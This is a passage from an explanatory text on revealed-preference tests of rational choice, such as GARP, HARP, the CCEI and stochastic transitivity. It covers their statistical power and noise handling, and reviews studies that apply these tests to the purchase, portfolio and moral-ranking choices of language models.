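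Any two price pairs in the same small square are less than 0.05 apart, so if a square contains at least one question, every fitting function is within 0.1 of the true one throughout that square. About 8,200 random questions are enough for a 95% probability that every small square contains at least one. In that case, every fitting function is within 0.1 of the true one at every budget.

The same calculation illustrates the other two theorems. Asking 10,000 questions raises the confidence at a margin of 0.1 to 99.4%. With only 2,000 questions, the smallest margin guaranteed at 95% confidence is about 0.19. These margins are not small, since an agent that splits its income equally buys between 0.25 and 0.5 units of each good.

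Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the number of questions from 8,200 to about 36,000, a factor of 4.4. This is much less than 32, partly because the draws are uniform, while the paper's bound has to hold for any sampling distribution. The number of questions also rises steeply with the number of goods. At a margin of 0.1, the calculation gives about 590,000 questions for three goods and 45 million for four.

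An evaluator who chooses the prices can do better than one who draws them at random. A regular grid of 15 × 15 = 225 questions puts every price pair within 0.05 of a question. If the system answers without noise, the grid therefore gives the two-good guarantee at 0.1 with certainty. The grid has to stay secret, because a developer who knew it could train the system to behave well on those questions.

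Gauthier and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of questions by assuming more about the system. They cite results by Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues (2014) for linear utility, where the number grows roughly as 1/ε, and for certain other families of utility function. The number falls further if the evaluator can choose each question based on earlier answers. These savings help in estimating the preferences of a system already known to maximise utility, but not in testing whether it does, because every system in these families satisfies GARP. Linear utility is also homothetic, so assuming it rules out violations of HARP as well.

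### Power in simulations

The guarantee has to cover the system that is hardest to detect, and most systems are easier. Gauthier and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many questions exact tests need to detect one kind of departure from the class.

The simulation used 500 agents with Cobb–Douglas demand, each spending fixed, randomly chosen shares of its income on four goods. It then perturbed their purchases in a way that breaks *Slutsky symmetry*, a property of every smooth demand function that comes from utility maximisation. Under symmetry, when an agent is compensated for price changes, the price of tea affects its demand for coffee exactly as the price of coffee affects its demand for tea. The parameter ε measures the size of the asymmetry, not the average gap between bundles, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.25.

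For each ε, they found the smallest number of purchases at which the test rejected at least 90% of the time. They then fitted the line log n = β₀ + β₁ log ε. The table gives their coefficients and the number of purchases these imply at each end of the range, assuming natural logarithms.

| Class tested | β₀ | β₁ | Purchases at ε = 0.02 | Purchases at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation (GARP) | 2.6448 | −0.4573 | 84 | 27 |
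| Homothetic (HARP) | 2.3719 | −0.0135 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakly separable | 2.0862 | −0.3363 | 30 | 13 |
| Expected utility | 0.7681 | −0.5589 | 19 | 5 |

These numbers are far smaller than the 45 million from the worst-case calculation. Halving ε increases the number of purchases for GARP by only about 37%.

The paper ranks the four classes by the required number in two different ways. In the main text, the order from highest to lowest is utility maximisation, homotheticity, separability and expected utility. In the appendix, which fits a different curve to the same simulations, it is utility maximisation, separability, expected utility and homotheticity.

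The first ordering follows the values of β₀, which are predictions for ε = 1, four times the largest value simulated. On the fitted lines, testing homotheticity takes more purchases than testing separability only when ε is above about 0.4. The appendix's ordering is right for small departures, but homotheticity and expected utility swap places when ε is above about 0.05. Testing GARP takes the most purchases throughout the simulated range.

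Gauthier and colleagues conclude that GARP may appear to succeed in real data partly because it is weak at detecting small departures, while expected utility may be rejected often because its test detects negligible ones. The simulations give this some support, since GARP needs several times as many purchases as the expected-utility test. A second pattern of asymmetry gave similar rankings. The simulated prices varied more than in most real datasets, so GARP would probably do worse in practice. The simulations tested only necessary conditions for separability, so an exact test might need fewer purchases.

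The result for homotheticity is hard to generalise. The unperturbed agents are homothetic, so HARP can never reject them, and the number of purchases needed to reject the perturbed agents must grow without limit as ε approaches zero. The nearly flat line therefore can't continue far below 0.02. The perturbation also grows with the square of income, so it breaks homotheticity directly as well as symmetry. Even a small ε can change purchases substantially. Some perturbed purchases are negative, according to the paper, which can happen only if the perturbation is larger than the original purchase.

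### GARP with many goods

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* proves that, for a fixed number of purchases, the probability that a uniformly random consumer violates GARP falls exponentially as the number of goods grows. The proof assumes that price ratios stay within fixed bounds and that prices continue to differ across goods.

Extending the two-purchase example to K goods shows why. In the first question, half of the goods cost 1 and the other half cost 2, and in the second question the prices swap. A purchase would have been affordable in the other question only if the consumer spent at most a third of its income on the goods that were cheap when it bought them. A GARP violation requires this of both purchases.

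With two goods, a random consumer often spends so unevenly. With twenty, it spreads its money over ten cheap goods and ten expensive ones, and the totals for the two halves tend to be close to equal. HARP suffers from the same effect, although it remains more powerful than GARP:

| Goods | Random consumer violates GARP | Random consumer violates HARP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

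The general proof extends this reasoning to cycles of any length. Every cycle has at least one comparison in which the average good was more expensive in one question than in the question it is compared with. For that comparison to count as a revealed preference, the consumer's spending must lean heavily towards the goods that were not more expensive, which rarely happens when spending is random and spread over many goods.

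The paper's simulations use price variation matched to supermarket purchases by 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, random consumers pass GARP more than 90% of the time once there are nine goods. Doubling the purchases to twenty raises the number of goods needed for that pass rate only to thirteen. Even with fifty purchases, they pass 95% of the time when there are twenty goods.

Better budgets strengthen the test more than extra purchases do. With 25 purchases over twenty goods, random consumers pass 99% of the time when prices vary as they did at the supermarket, but 60% of the time on budgets built like those in an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2014). Choosing budgets adaptively can weaken the test. One method scales each new budget so that the previous purchase is exactly affordable. With ten goods and twenty purchases, random consumers passed 97% of the time under this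 method, against 77% with ordinary random budgets. The method can fail because an extreme price ratio can push the next budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others.

Testing a narrower class also restores some power. With 24 goods and ten purchases, random consumers almost always pass GARP. If the evaluator also requires GARP to hold within each of three groups of eight goods, as weak separability implies, the pass rate falls to 73%. With six groups of four goods, it falls to 7%. But a rejection might then mean only that the system's preferences are not separable in that way.

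An evaluator who writes the questions can avoid most of the loss of power by offering only two or three goods. The loss also depends on the random consumer spreading its money widely. If the consumer instead spends its whole income on one good, picked at random each time, then in the K-good example it violates GARP whenever it picks an expensive good in both questions. The probability of this is 1/4, regardless of the number of goods.

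## How often does noise make a test reject a system inside the class?

An exact test never rejects a member of the class that always chooses the option its utility function ranks highest. But language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a system with a stable ranking will sometimes choose a lower-ranked option. An exact test treats each of these slips as a real preference.

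### Random flips in pairwise choices

Suppose a system ranks A above B and B above C, but each of its answers comes out reversed with probability q, independently of the others. Its answers about the three pairs can form a cycle in two ways:

- Only the answer about A and C flips. This has probability q(1 − q)².
- The other two answers flip, and the answer about A and C does not. This has probability q²(1 − q).

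The sum is q(1 − q), so at q = 0.1 the cycle test rejects this system 9% of the time. If the evaluator tests ten separate triples of options, the system passes only if none of them contains a cycle. The false rejection rate is then 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

Majority votes reduce false rejections. If the evaluator asks each question five times and keeps the more common answer, that answer is wrong only when at least three of the five flip, which has probability 0.0086 at q = 0.1. The table gives the false rejection rates for the same q.

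| Design | One answer per question | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate triples (30 questions) | 61% | 8% |
| Every pair of eight options (28 questions) | 88% | 16% |

A test that covers every pair of eight options passes a system that answers at random far less often than a test of ten separate triples does. But it also rejects a noisy system inside the class more often, because each answer belongs to six triples and one flipped answer can create a cycle in any of them.

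The evaluator can also reject only when at least three of the ten triples contain a cycle. This cuts the false rejection rate to 5.4% with no extra questions, but a system that answers by coin flip then passes 53% of the time instead of 5.6%. Taking the majority of five answers to each question keeps that pass rate at 5.6%, because the majority of five coin flips is also a coin flip, but it requires 150 answers instead of 30.

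### Errors that repeats do not remove

Majority votes work only if the errors are independent. Suppose a system ranks A above C, but picks C 70% of the time when C comes first in the question. If the evaluator always lists C first, repeating the question makes a wrong result more likely. One answer is wrong 70% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong 98% of the time.

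Asking in both orders can fix this. If the same system picks A 90% of the time when A comes first, it picks A 60% of the time on average over the two orders, so a majority vote over enough repeats in both orders gives the right answer. But other biases can remain. For example, the wording of the question may favour one option in either position, and every repeat with that wording has the same bias. If the evaluator runs the model at a setting where it always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a question word for word adds no information.

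Repeating each question and taking the majority answer can also turn consistent preferences into a cycle. Suppose a system draws a new ranking for each answer, with equal chances of A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B (best to worst). Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majorities tend to form a cycle. With one answer per pair, the cycle test rejects this system a third of the time. With the majority of five answers per pair, it rejects the system about half the time, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of repeats grows.

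An evaluator testing for a single stable utility function is right to reject this system, because no such function describes it. But these rejections are false if the evaluator only wants to know whether each answer comes from some consistent preference.

### Testing homotheticity with scaled pairs

An evaluator can test homotheticity directly by asking the same comparison at two sizes, but has to allow for some disagreement if the answers are noisy. Suppose the evaluator asks about each of 100 pairs of bundles twice, once with the original quantities and once with every quantity multiplied by 100, and q is 0.1.

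A homothetic system has the same true preference at both sizes, so its two answers differ only when exactly one of them flips. This has probability 2q(1 − q) = 0.18, so the answers differ on about 18 pairs. If the true preference reverses between the two sizes, the answers differ when both flip or neither does, which has probability 0.82.

Suppose the evaluator rejects homotheticity at 25 or more disagreements. If the pairs are a random sample, the number of disagreements has a binomial distribution, which gives these exact probabilities:

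| Share of true preferences that reverse | Expected disagreements | Test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None (homothetic) | 18.0 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 21.2 | 20.7% |
| 20% | 30.8 | 91.6% |

The test is good at detecting a system that reverses a fifth of its preferences, but it has about an 80% chance of missing one that reverses a twentieth. Lowering the threshold to 24 would raise the false rejection rate to 8%.

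More answers would help, and if errors are independent, repeating the original questions helps more than adding new pairs. Suppose the evaluator can collect 1,000 answers instead of 200. With 500 pairs and a threshold of 105 disagreements, the test detects the system with 5% reversals about 57% of the time. With the original 100 pairs, five answers to each question and a threshold of five disagreements between majority answers, it detects the system 79% of the time. Both designs keep false rejections below 5%.

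### If the evaluator misjudges the noise

The threshold of 25 is right only if q is 0.1. The next table shows what happens at that threshold for other values.

| True q | Rejects a homothetic system | Rejects a system with 20% reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 5.0% | 92% |
| 0.15 | 58% | 99% |

If q is 0.15, the test rejects more than half of all homothetic systems. An evaluator can guard against this by adding controls, such as another 100 pairs, each asked twice at the *same* size. A homothetic system's two answers should disagree about equally often on the scaled pairs and the controls, whatever q is. If the evaluator rejects when the scaled pairs have at least ten more disagreements than the controls, the false rejection rate is about 4% at q = 0.1 and 6% at q = 0.15. But the power against 20% reversals at q = 0.1 falls from 92% to about 71%.

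The error rate may also vary from pair to pair, since a system is more likely to err when it finds two options nearly equal. This variation alone does not cause false rejections. If half the pairs have q = 0 and the other half q = 0.2, the average is still 0.1, but a homothetic system now disagrees with itself on only 16 pairs, and the test rejects it 1.4% of the time.

The problem is worse if the error rate depends on bundle size. The difference in value between (300, 700) and (600, 400) may be a hundred times the difference between (3, 7) and (6, 4), so a system may choose more reliably between the larger bundles. If q is 0.1 for the large bundles and 0.2 for the small ones, a homothetic system gives inconsistent answers on 26 pairs, and an evaluator who measured q only on the large bundles rejects it about 63% of the time. Controls solve this too if half use small bundles and half use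 large ones. They then produce about 25 disagreements, close to the 26 for the scaled pairs.

Errors near indifference also reduce power, and no control can restore it. If a system is only slightly outside the homothetic class, its preferences reverse mainly on pairs it finds nearly equal, which it also answers least reliably. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are nearly equal, with q = 0.4, and the rest have q = 0.025, so that the average is again 0.1. A homothetic system then disagrees with itself on 13.5 pairs on average, and a system that reverses all the nearly equal pairs disagrees with itself on 14.3. At a threshold of 25, the test detects the second system less than 1% of the time. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the two systems give almost the same number of disagreements.

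### Noise in purchases

A small error in a purchase can violate HARP when two questions have similar prices. Suppose a system has an income of 10 and, without error, follows the homothetic rule of spending half on each good. At prices (1, 1) it buys (5, 5). At prices (1.02, 1) it would buy about (4.9, 5) without error, but it spends an extra 1% of its income on the first good and buys (5, 4.9). The cross-costs are 0.99 and 1.01. Their product is 0.9999, which is below 1, so HARP rejects the system.

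In 1985, Varian proposed a statistical test that allows for errors like this. The hypothesis is that the *intended* purchases satisfy GARP and that each observed quantity equals the intended one plus a random error. The evaluator finds the smallest changes to the observed quantities that would make the data satisfy GARP, and rejects the hypothesis if even those changes are too large to be plausible errors.

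In the earlier example of (2, 4) bought at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) bought at prices (2, 1), the smallest such change moves the bundles to (2.4, 4.2) and (3.6, 1.8). (These exact points still violate GARP, but a slightly larger change in the same direction removes the violation.) The squares of the four changes add up to 0.4. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the sum of their squares exceeds 9.49σ² only 5% of the time. If the intended purchases satisfy GARP, the squares of the true errors must add up to at least 0.4, so the evaluator can reject GARP at the 5% level if σ is below about 0.2. If σ is larger, the errors could have caused the violation.

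The result therefore depends on σ. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, object that Varian's method requires normal errors with a known variance. Their method requires only a *centring condition*, for example that the errors average zero across subjects in each question. Some condition is needed because unrestricted errors could explain any data. The method tests whether any errors that meet the condition could reconcile the observed data with utility maximisation, and it lets each subject have a different utility function.

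In one of their simulations, every household discounted the future exponentially, but the data contained measurement error. An exact test of exponential discounting wrongly rejected it in 79.4% of cases, while their method kept to its intended false rejection rate of 5%.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014), in which 154 people each divided money among three states of the world on 50 budgets. Only 13% of them passed the exact test of utility maximisation. The result of the statistical test depended on where Aguiar and Kashaev placed the errors:

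| Assumed error | Test statistic | Critical value | Utility maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects misread prices | 17.9 | 179.6 | not rejected |
| Subjects' hands slip when choosing | 299.1 | 179.6 | rejected |

Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that misread prices are probably the main source of error in such experiments. The inference is weak because the assumption about prices may fit only because it is more permissive, but they also support both assumptions with data on how accurately people read and click on a graph of the budget. That evidence does not apply to a language model that reads prices as text, so an evaluator would have to find out separately what kinds of error the model makes. The method also tests a whole population at once, so to test a single model, the evaluator would have to treat each of many independent runs of the full set of questions as a separate subject.

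### Cut-offs for the CCEI

Many economists deal with noise more simply, by accepting any dataset whose CCEI is above a cut-off such as 0.95. This requires no assumption about errors, but it doesn't give a false rejection rate.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the CCEI by giving it an exact meaning. If the CCEI is 0.95, there is a utility function for which the system could not have saved materially more than 5% of its spending in any question and still reached the same utility. The same interpretation applies to narrower classes, such as expected utility.

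A cut-off of 0.95 is therefore an exact test of a wider class of systems, those that never pass up a better bundle costing at most 95% of their budget. Such a system always scores at least 0.95. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2020) gives a related interpretation, in which the index measures how different two options must be before the agent can tell them apart. Both interpretations suit a system that errs only between options of similar value, but they don't cover one that usually chooses well and occasionally makes a large mistake.

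Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that the index's values are hard to interpret and that cut-offs have no real basis. Varian proposed a cut-off of 0.95 by analogy with statistical significance, and admitted doing so for "sentimental reasons".

Echenique also rejects the common reading that an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of its income. If the data violate GARP, no utility function fits the choices, so it is unclear what the agent could have achieved for less. In one of his examples, an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 could have bought the same two bundles for 35% less by buying each in the question where it bought the other. He accepts Polisson and Quah's wording as the closest link to waste, but points out that it guarantees an inefficiency of about 20% in only one question.

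Echenique's criticism of using the index to rank agents matters more for an evaluator. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each make ten purchases and switch between the same two preferences. Alice uses one of them for nine purchases, while Bob alternates. Alice is more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8 because the index depends on the worst conflict, not on how often it occurs. The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish them, since nine of Alice's choices are consistent with each other but only five of Bob's are. In another example, the agent whose preferences change more gets the higher CCEI.

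The CCEI depends on the worst conflict in the data, which makes a fixed cut-off especially unreliable when answers are noisy. Adding questions can lower the CCEI but never raise it, because every conflict in the smaller dataset remains in the larger one. Suppose a noisy system inside the class scores below 0.95 on 5% of batches of 25 questions. If the evaluator pools four independent batches, the system will score below 0.95 at least 18% of the time. An evaluator who asks a language model thousands of questions therefore can't rely on a cut-off from experiments in which people answered a few dozen.

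Echenique recommends reporting several measures and mentions some that come with a statistical test. One, by Cherchye, Demuynck, De Rock and Lanier (2020), takes random rather than rational behaviour as the hypothesis to reject. This limits how often a random chooser counts as rational, but rejecting randomness is much weaker evidence than fitting a utility function.

Andrews avoids cut-offs by penalizing a model during training according to how far the index falls below 1. Training requires only that better choices get a lower penalty. Andrews accepts that the problems of interpretation remain.

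### Allowing preferences themselves to be random

A *random-utility test* lets the utility function vary from one answer to the next. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) develops such a test for survey data, where each purchase comes from a different household. The hypothesis is that every choice maximises some utility function, drawn from a probability distribution that is the same for every budget.

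Consider two budgets with an income of 10 each, one with prices (1, 2) and the other with prices (2, 1). A purchase on one budget can conflict with a purchase on the other only if it includes more than 10/3 units of the good that is more expensive on its own budget. No single utility function leads to such purchases on both budgets, so if choices come from a mixture of utility functions, the share of such purchases on the first budget plus the share on the second cannot exceed 1. If a system makes them 60% of the time on each budget, the shares add up to 1.2, and no mixture of utility functions explains its choices.

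For more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye proceed as follows.

1. Cut each budget line into segments wherever another budget crosses it. Only the segment matters for the test, not the exact purchase.
2. List every combination of segments, one per budget, that a single utility function could produce.
3. Check whether some weighted average of these combinations matches the observed frequencies.
4. If none does, measure the distance to the nearest weighted average, and use simulated resampling to judge whether chance could explain it.

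In simulations with three budgets, their main method rejected between 2% and 7% of the time, against a target of 5%, when the true frequencies were at the edge of what the hypothesis allows. It rejected one distribution outside the hypothesis 33% of the time with 100 choices per budget and 98% of the time with 1,000. An evaluator can collect that many answers from a language model by repeating each question, which would be hard with a single person.

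Kitamura and Stoye also applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999. The estimated frequencies did not fit the hypothesis perfectly, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of coherence, because even completely random choice can satisfy the hypothesis. An agent that always spends a fixed share of its income on each good maximises a homothetic utility function. If a system draws that share uniformly between 0 and 1 for every question, its purchases spread evenly along each budget line, exactly like those of a uniformly random consumer. No amount of data can therefore show that this consumer violates the random-utility hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is restricted to homothetic utility.

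*Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2018) adapts the test to shoppers who decide for themselves how much to spend. This version compares prices instead of bundles. A shopper should prefer one set of prices to a second if the bundle bought at the second would be cheaper at the first. The test can use observed frequencies directly, even when shoppers spend different amounts. According to the paper, though, it does not suit experiments that set the budget, so an evaluator would have to let the system choose its total spending.

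### Probabilistic versions of transitivity

For pairwise choices, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, test two hypotheses on language models:

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if the system picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time.
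- The *mixture model* requires that the choice frequencies could come from drawing a consistent ranking at random for each answer. This is the random-utility hypothesis for pairwise choices.

A system with a stable ranking and independent flips satisfies both hypotheses, as long as q is below one half. But neither hypothesis implies the other. The earlier system that draws from three rankings satisfies the mixture model and violates weak stochastic transitivity. Now suppose a system picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. It satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings produces these rates. At least 80% of the rankings drawn would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, but the system picks A over C only 60% of the time.

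Song and colleagues compare each hypothesis with an unrestricted alternative using a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the observed answers under the hypothesis divided by their probability under the alternative. They count a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, a ratio below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. The inconclusive range is useful when data are few, but the thresholds do not set a false rejection rate.

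Asking each question in both orders and combining the answers hides some failures. A system that always picks the option listed first chooses each option in a pair half the time. These frequencies satisfy both hypotheses, even though the choices don't depend on what the options are. The evaluator should also compare the answers from the two orders.

### Do the sample-size guarantees survive noise?

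The sample-size guarantees for exact tests assume noiseless choices, but Gauthier and colleagues remark that their results "remain valid" if the observed purchases contain errors with mean zero and finite variance. They argue that demand functions are still learnable from such data, as Bartlett and colleagues showed in 1994.

A utility class may well remain learnable when the data are noisy, because an algorithm can average out the errors. But zero false rejections are no longer guaranteed. That guarantee depends on a member's own demand function fitting every observed purchase, which it no longer does when there is noise.

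With two goods, HARP requires that the ratio of good 1 to good 2 not rise as the relative price of good 1 rises. As the evaluator draws more random prices from a fixed range, some of the relative prices become almost identical. Without noise, a system with smooth demand would buy almost the same ratio at all of them, so noise determines the order. With five such questions, the ratios fall in the required order only once in 120 times on average. The false rejection rate therefore approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, and the power guarantee holds only because the test rejects nearly every system.

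The functional test has a similar problem, because it starts by fitting a smooth function exactly through every purchase. With noisy data, there may be no such function with the assumed Lipschitz constant.

Another test uses learnability. Suppose a noise-tolerant algorithm learns the system's demand function to within ε/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator rejects the system if the learned function is more than ε/2 from every demand function in the class. The test then wrongly rejects a system inside the class with probability at most δ, because the learned function is usually within ε/2 of the system's own demand function, which is in the class. It rejects a system more than ε from the class with probability at least 1 − δ, because any function within ε/2 of that system's demand function is more than ε/2 from the class.

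This test rejects a system inside the class with probability up to δ. It also requires the evaluator to calculate the distance from the fitted function to the nearest member of the class, which is harder than checking GARP or HARP.

Even this repair relies on errors that average zero, and many don't. A system that means to buy none of a good can err only by buying too much of it. In pairwise choices, a flip always replaces the preferred option with the other one, so if flips occur with probability q, a system that prefers A picks it with probability 1 − q rather than 1.

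## What have consistency tests found in language models?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to test whether a GPT model's purchases satisfy GARP. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. In the task's four versions, the two goods were payouts from two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 purchases in all.

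GPT-3.5 nearly always passed consistency tests that 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed. But its scores depended heavily on how the prices were worded. The original wording gave the number of units that one point buys, and a second wording described the same budgets by giving the number of points that one unit costs. In another variation, the model picked from eleven listed bundles instead of naming its own.

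| Goods | Runs without a violation | Mean CCEI | People's mean CCEI | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

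Both changes lowered people's scores too, but by less. Random sampling of words explains little of the model's drop, because the main runs set the model to give its most likely answer, and adding randomness barely changed the scores.

Even the near-perfect scores may reveal little about the model's tastes. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility formula to the purchases with two parameters, one for the weight on one of the two amounts and one for how readily the agent switches to whatever is cheaper. For GPT-3.5 both were close to 0.5 in all four versions, while people's varied widely. An agent with both parameters at exactly 0.5 divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates in the question. If one point buys 0.9 units of A or 0.3 units of B, it spends 75 points on A and 25 on B. A model could apply this rule without regard to what the goods are and would pass GARP every time. The rule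 might break down when the same budget is described with different numbers, which would fit the lower scores.

Andrews argues that inconsistent answers to two descriptions of the same problem should count as a violation. On that view, an evaluator should mix several wordings within one batch of questions. A system whose choices depend on the wording may pass a test that uses only one.

Telling GPT-3.5 to act as an elderly, female or college-educated decision-maker, among other identities, made no clear difference to its scores. But Wen (2025), as summarised by Andrews, found that professional roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent with GARP.

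### Putting prices on moral answers

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) extended the budget method to moral opinions. Seror gave 39 models five statements to rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, the model chose one of 100 combinations of ratings, all of which used the same total budget. In one round, for example, raising the first rating by a point might use twice as much of the budget as raising any other. In other rounds, the model used the budget to lower some of the ratings instead.

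Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated choosers. None of the seven satisfied GARP exactly, and the lowest CCEI among them was 0.333.

If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have reached this standard. Seven or more would have reached it only about 0.3% of the time, assuming the models' results are independent. So at least some of the models probably did better than random, but the test doesn't show which of the seven reached the standard by luck.

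The design can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Seror's test assumes that a model prefers the combination it picks to every cheaper one, including combinations that were not on its list. If the model's favourite was missing, its second choice may contradict its answers in other rounds. Seror acknowledges this, so he compares models with random choosers instead of requiring them to pass GARP. An evaluator could avoid the problem by comparing each pick only with the other 99 combinations on the list, but having fewer comparisons would reduce the test's power.

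The random benchmark does catch the obvious failure of answering "Option 1" in every round, as several models did. Because the lists were in random order, this amounts to choosing at random.

### Does the order of the options change the ranking?

Song and colleagues applied their two probabilistic versions of transitivity to ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The questions came from five sets of five gambles that psychologists had used to look for intransitive choices in people. Each model compared every pair in both orders, with six ways of writing the numbers and ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved models trained to chat or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Eight of the 11 came from questions that gave the chances of winning as percentages instead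 of fractions.

False acceptance is the main threat to this result. Song and colleagues combined the answers from the two orders before testing them, so a model that always picks the first gamble would pass. The versions without chat training never failed, which could mean either that they had stable preferences or that their answers depended little on the gambles.

Some of the same researchers later kept the two orders separate in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), which asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. The situations described seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. The 21 pairs of wrongs at six levels gave 126 questions, and each model answered all of them in both orders. The researchers avoided sampling noise by recording each model's probability for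 each answer instead of sampling answers.

This gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities, one for each model, severity level and order:

| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking that the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of consistent rankings | 13 of 60 |

A system that leaned at random towards one option in each pair would meet the first requirement only 0.24% of the time, so the models' answers clearly had some structure. But some of that structure could come from the order of the options. If the questions always list the seven wrongs in the same sequence, a model that always leans towards the first option will appear to have a perfect ranking, and swapping the options will reverse it.

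Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one case, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model. It met the first requirement in 10 of its 12 sets, and its results were the same in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

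Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over both orders and all six severity levels. Four of the five models now satisfied the first requirement and the mixture model, and all four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artefact of aggregation.

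However, the averaging covered both the order of the options and the severity levels. Averaging over orders cancels a bias towards one position, which an evaluator may well want, but averaging over severity levels combines answers to different questions, so the result may not describe any decision the model made. Averaging over the two orders separately at each severity level would show how much of the apparent agreement comes from each kind of averaging.

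### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, averaged over the two orders but kept the questions separate. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return from 2% to 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) from 10% to 55%. Seven of the models had public weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read the model's score for each answer directly. For the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, they estimated the probability of each answer by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

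Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. The models were also mostly transitive. The transitivity score is the share of triples with A ranked above B and B above C in which the model also ranks A above C. Four models scored a perfect 1.000. The lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, compared with about 0.5 for a system that tossed a coin for each pair.

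These questions may be easier than Wasson and colleagues'. Two numbers describe each portfolio, and a simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' scores. Any system that follows such a formula will rank portfolios transitively. No comparable formula exists for weighing disloyalty against physical harm. Violations are also more likely when options are close in value, and portfolios from such a wide range will often be far apart in value.

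Sampling noise could have caused some of the closed models' failures. The transitivity test used 25 answers to each question for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. If a model has a 55% chance of picking one portfolio each time, there is about a 31% chance that it will pick the other in most of its 25 answers.

Buchanan and Foster also offered the models two identical portfolios. A model with no label bias would choose each label half the time and score 1, while a model that always chose the same label would score 0. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice between two portfolios of nearly equal value.

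All 12 models were risk-averse, and their estimated risk aversion varied almost fourfold. Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion and tested it on new portfolios. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report put both outside. Still, the estimates are close to the targets, which suggests that training can give a model a particular utility function, at least for questions in the same format.

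### What happens when there are more than two options?

The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others. This tested *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which in their version requires the odds of choosing portfolio A over portfolio B to stay the same when the inferior portfolio is added. A score of 1 means the odds did not change, and a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

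This requirement is stricter than having a stable ranking, because the odds can change without the favourite changing. The score also depends on how decisively a model answers. Buchanan and Foster estimate how much a model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) increase when a portfolio's expected return rises by one percentage point. Dividing the shift implied by each average score by this sensitivity gives a rough measure of the disturbance in percentage points of return.

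| Model | Sensitivity to return | Score | Size of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
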